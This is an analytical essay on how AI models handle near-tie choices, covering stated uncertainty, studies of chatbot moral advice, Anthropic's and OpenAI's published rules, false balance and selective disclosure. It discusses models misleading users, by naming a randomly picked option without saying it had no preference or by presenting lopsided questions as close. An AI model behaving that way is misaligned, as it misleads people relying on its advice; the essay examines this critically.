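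A simpler prompt, which asked for detailed thinking from every relevant perspective and a statement of uncertainty before the decision, did nearly as well by this measure. The share of outputs with no stated uncertainty was 14% for GPT-5.4 nano, 4% for Sonnet and zero for the other two models. Both Claude models did better with the simpler prompt than with the five-section prompt, which left their shares at 20% to 25%. Three of the four models stated more separate doubts with the five-section prompt, but most of the improvement seems to come from asking for uncertainty at all.

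Stating more doubt isn't always better. A prompt that requires a section on uncertainty will probably produce one even when the choice is clear. The five-section prompt also requires a model to state what is uncertain about the consequences, so the model could list doubts about the facts and never mention that the values are evenly balanced. Cooper and Velásquez report that their prompt made each model's decisions on a given dilemma less varied, even though the outputs expressed more doubt. Hubbard and colleagues warn about this mismatch.

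### How advice affects the person who reads it

A misleading recommendation matters more if people follow it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied ChatGPT's moral advice soon after the chatbot's release, in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*. They found that the advice was highly inconsistent but still influenced people's moral judgments, even when people knew it came from a chatbot. People also underestimated its influence on them. The experiment had 767 participants, according to bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*.

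The tested model is long obsolete, so its inconsistency is now mostly of historical interest. The result about people is probably more relevant today. A later experiment, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that advice influenced people whether or not it came with reasons.

These results are discouraging for disclosure. Telling people that the adviser was a chatbot didn't remove its influence, and people followed advice that gave no reasons. Nadia might therefore follow a randomly picked name even if the assistant explained that it was random. But neither experiment compared confident advice with hedged advice, so we don't know how much saying "this was close" would weaken the advice's influence.

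A hedge can also have effects that nobody intended, as the extra missed treatments in the study by Jabbour and colleagues suggest.

By not naming its pick at first, an assistant can rely less on the reader's ability to discount its advice. The good reply to Nadia sets out the comparison, asks what matters more to her and offers a pick only if she still wants one. She can then express any preference of her own before the assistant's answer can change it.

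### What developers' published rules ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be honest, thoughtful and exceptionally helpful, but doesn't commit it to one ethical theory. The constitution suggests "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions", as quoted by rickmossart in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*. This means Claude's confidence in a moral view, or in a view about what morality is, should match the strength of the case for it. Lawfare reports that the document prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, so Claude should present balanced perspectives rather than argue for one.

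OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

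OpenAI's approach to sensitive subjects resembles Anthropic's. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, without promoting an agenda. In the new Spec, OpenAI tries to avoid both blind obedience and paternalism on personal decisions. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model may raise consequences a user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

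The poor reply to Nadia fits neither document well, because it overstates how much the assistant knows and does little to help her think. The documents differ slightly on what the assistant should do instead. An assistant guided by calibrated moral uncertainty would admit doubt about whether children have a duty to look after their parents themselves, while one guided by support for human agency would ask what Nadia cares about and leave the decision to her.

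These principles still leave several kinds of near tie unsettled. Calibrated uncertainty is about which moral view is correct, so it doesn't cover incomparable options. Professional reticence covers public controversies, not where one man should live. Being truthful about uncertainty would cover the question about diabetes care. But an indifferent assistant isn't uncertain about anything, so it could be truthful about its uncertainty and still name an option it had picked at random, without mentioning that it had no preference. And respect for Nadia's agency doesn't determine what the assistant should do if she has reflected, is still torn and asks for a name.

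Worked examples could fill these gaps, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Examples about near ties would be more useful in pairs that show how the reply should differ between a close choice and a clearly lopsided one.

Published rules also describe what developers want, which isn't always what models do. In OpenAI's tests, compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole document, so they don't show how well either model handles close calls.

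### False balance, evasion and unread warnings

If developers reward models for disclosing close calls, the models may start to present lopsided questions as close. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* raised a similar worry about OpenAI's first Model Spec. The reader argued that institutions that don't want to look biased often present both sides vaguely, and that this isn't good enough when the stakes are high. The reader wanted AI to distinguish sharply between facts and values instead.

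If the care home had failed its last safety inspection, the assistant would mislead Nadia by telling her "there are good arguments on both sides." Disagreement in her family wouldn't by itself make the options close either, since one of her brothers might insist on the care home only because he hasn't read the inspection report.

An assistant should treat "this is close" as a claim that can be wrong. An assistant that calls every choice close has failed, even if each reply sounds fair. Testers can check for this by counting how often it makes the claim in clear cases and in near ties, just as they would count how often it answers "neither" in a forced-choice test.

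Disclosure, like abstention, can become a way to avoid answering. Hubbard and colleagues suggest that a simple fix might be to alert users to moral ambiguity and prevent the model from recommending an action. They think this could help people notice when a situation calls for their own moral judgment. That may be right for some users, but Nadia already knew her choice was hard, so the fix would not help her decide.

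They also suggest, more usefully, that models explain the trade-offs and the weight they give to different values. An assistant that does this takes a position Nadia can challenge. Once she understands that no reason favours either option, the assistant can also pick one for her with little harm if she asks.

Too many disclosures could make all of them useless. Users of coding agents already approve nearly every permission request, and a note about closeness on every reply would probably get as little attention. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to ration information. It defines the value of showing someone a piece of information as the amount by which it reduces that person's expected loss. A system that can show information only a limited number of times should do so where this value is highest, and never where it is negative.

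Suppose a user faces three equally common kinds of case and will read notes on only a third of them. The figures are invented.

| Kind of case | Chance of a mistake without a note | With a note | Value of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| B | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| C | 20% | 22% | −2 points |

The system should show notes only in cases of kind A. In cases of kind C, notes confuse the user, so the system should not show them even if she had unlimited patience.

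In tests on benchmark data, Giacchetta and colleagues found that selective disclosure beat both showing everything and showing nothing. In two studies with people, they compared disclosures the system chose with ones people requested. The system's choices led to better results in some tasks and about equal results in others. One possible reason for the difference is that people followed information less when it appeared automatically than when they asked for it.

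Those experiments used tasks with correct answers, such as spotting fraudulent emails. In a near tie, there may be no mistake to prevent, so the value of a note depends on what the person would do with it. Nadia might phone the care home, apply her own priorities or stop searching for a right answer that doesn't exist. A note is worth her attention if one of these is likely and the choice matters to her. It can be one sentence about why the options are close, with details available if she asks.

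When a choice affects other people's claims, they may need an explanation even if the user does not. The transplant coordinator may gain nothing from reading once more that two patients, Brandt and Alvarez, were tied, and she may have stopped reading such notes. The assistant should still record the tie and how it chose between them, because Brandt may later ask why Alvarez got the kidney.
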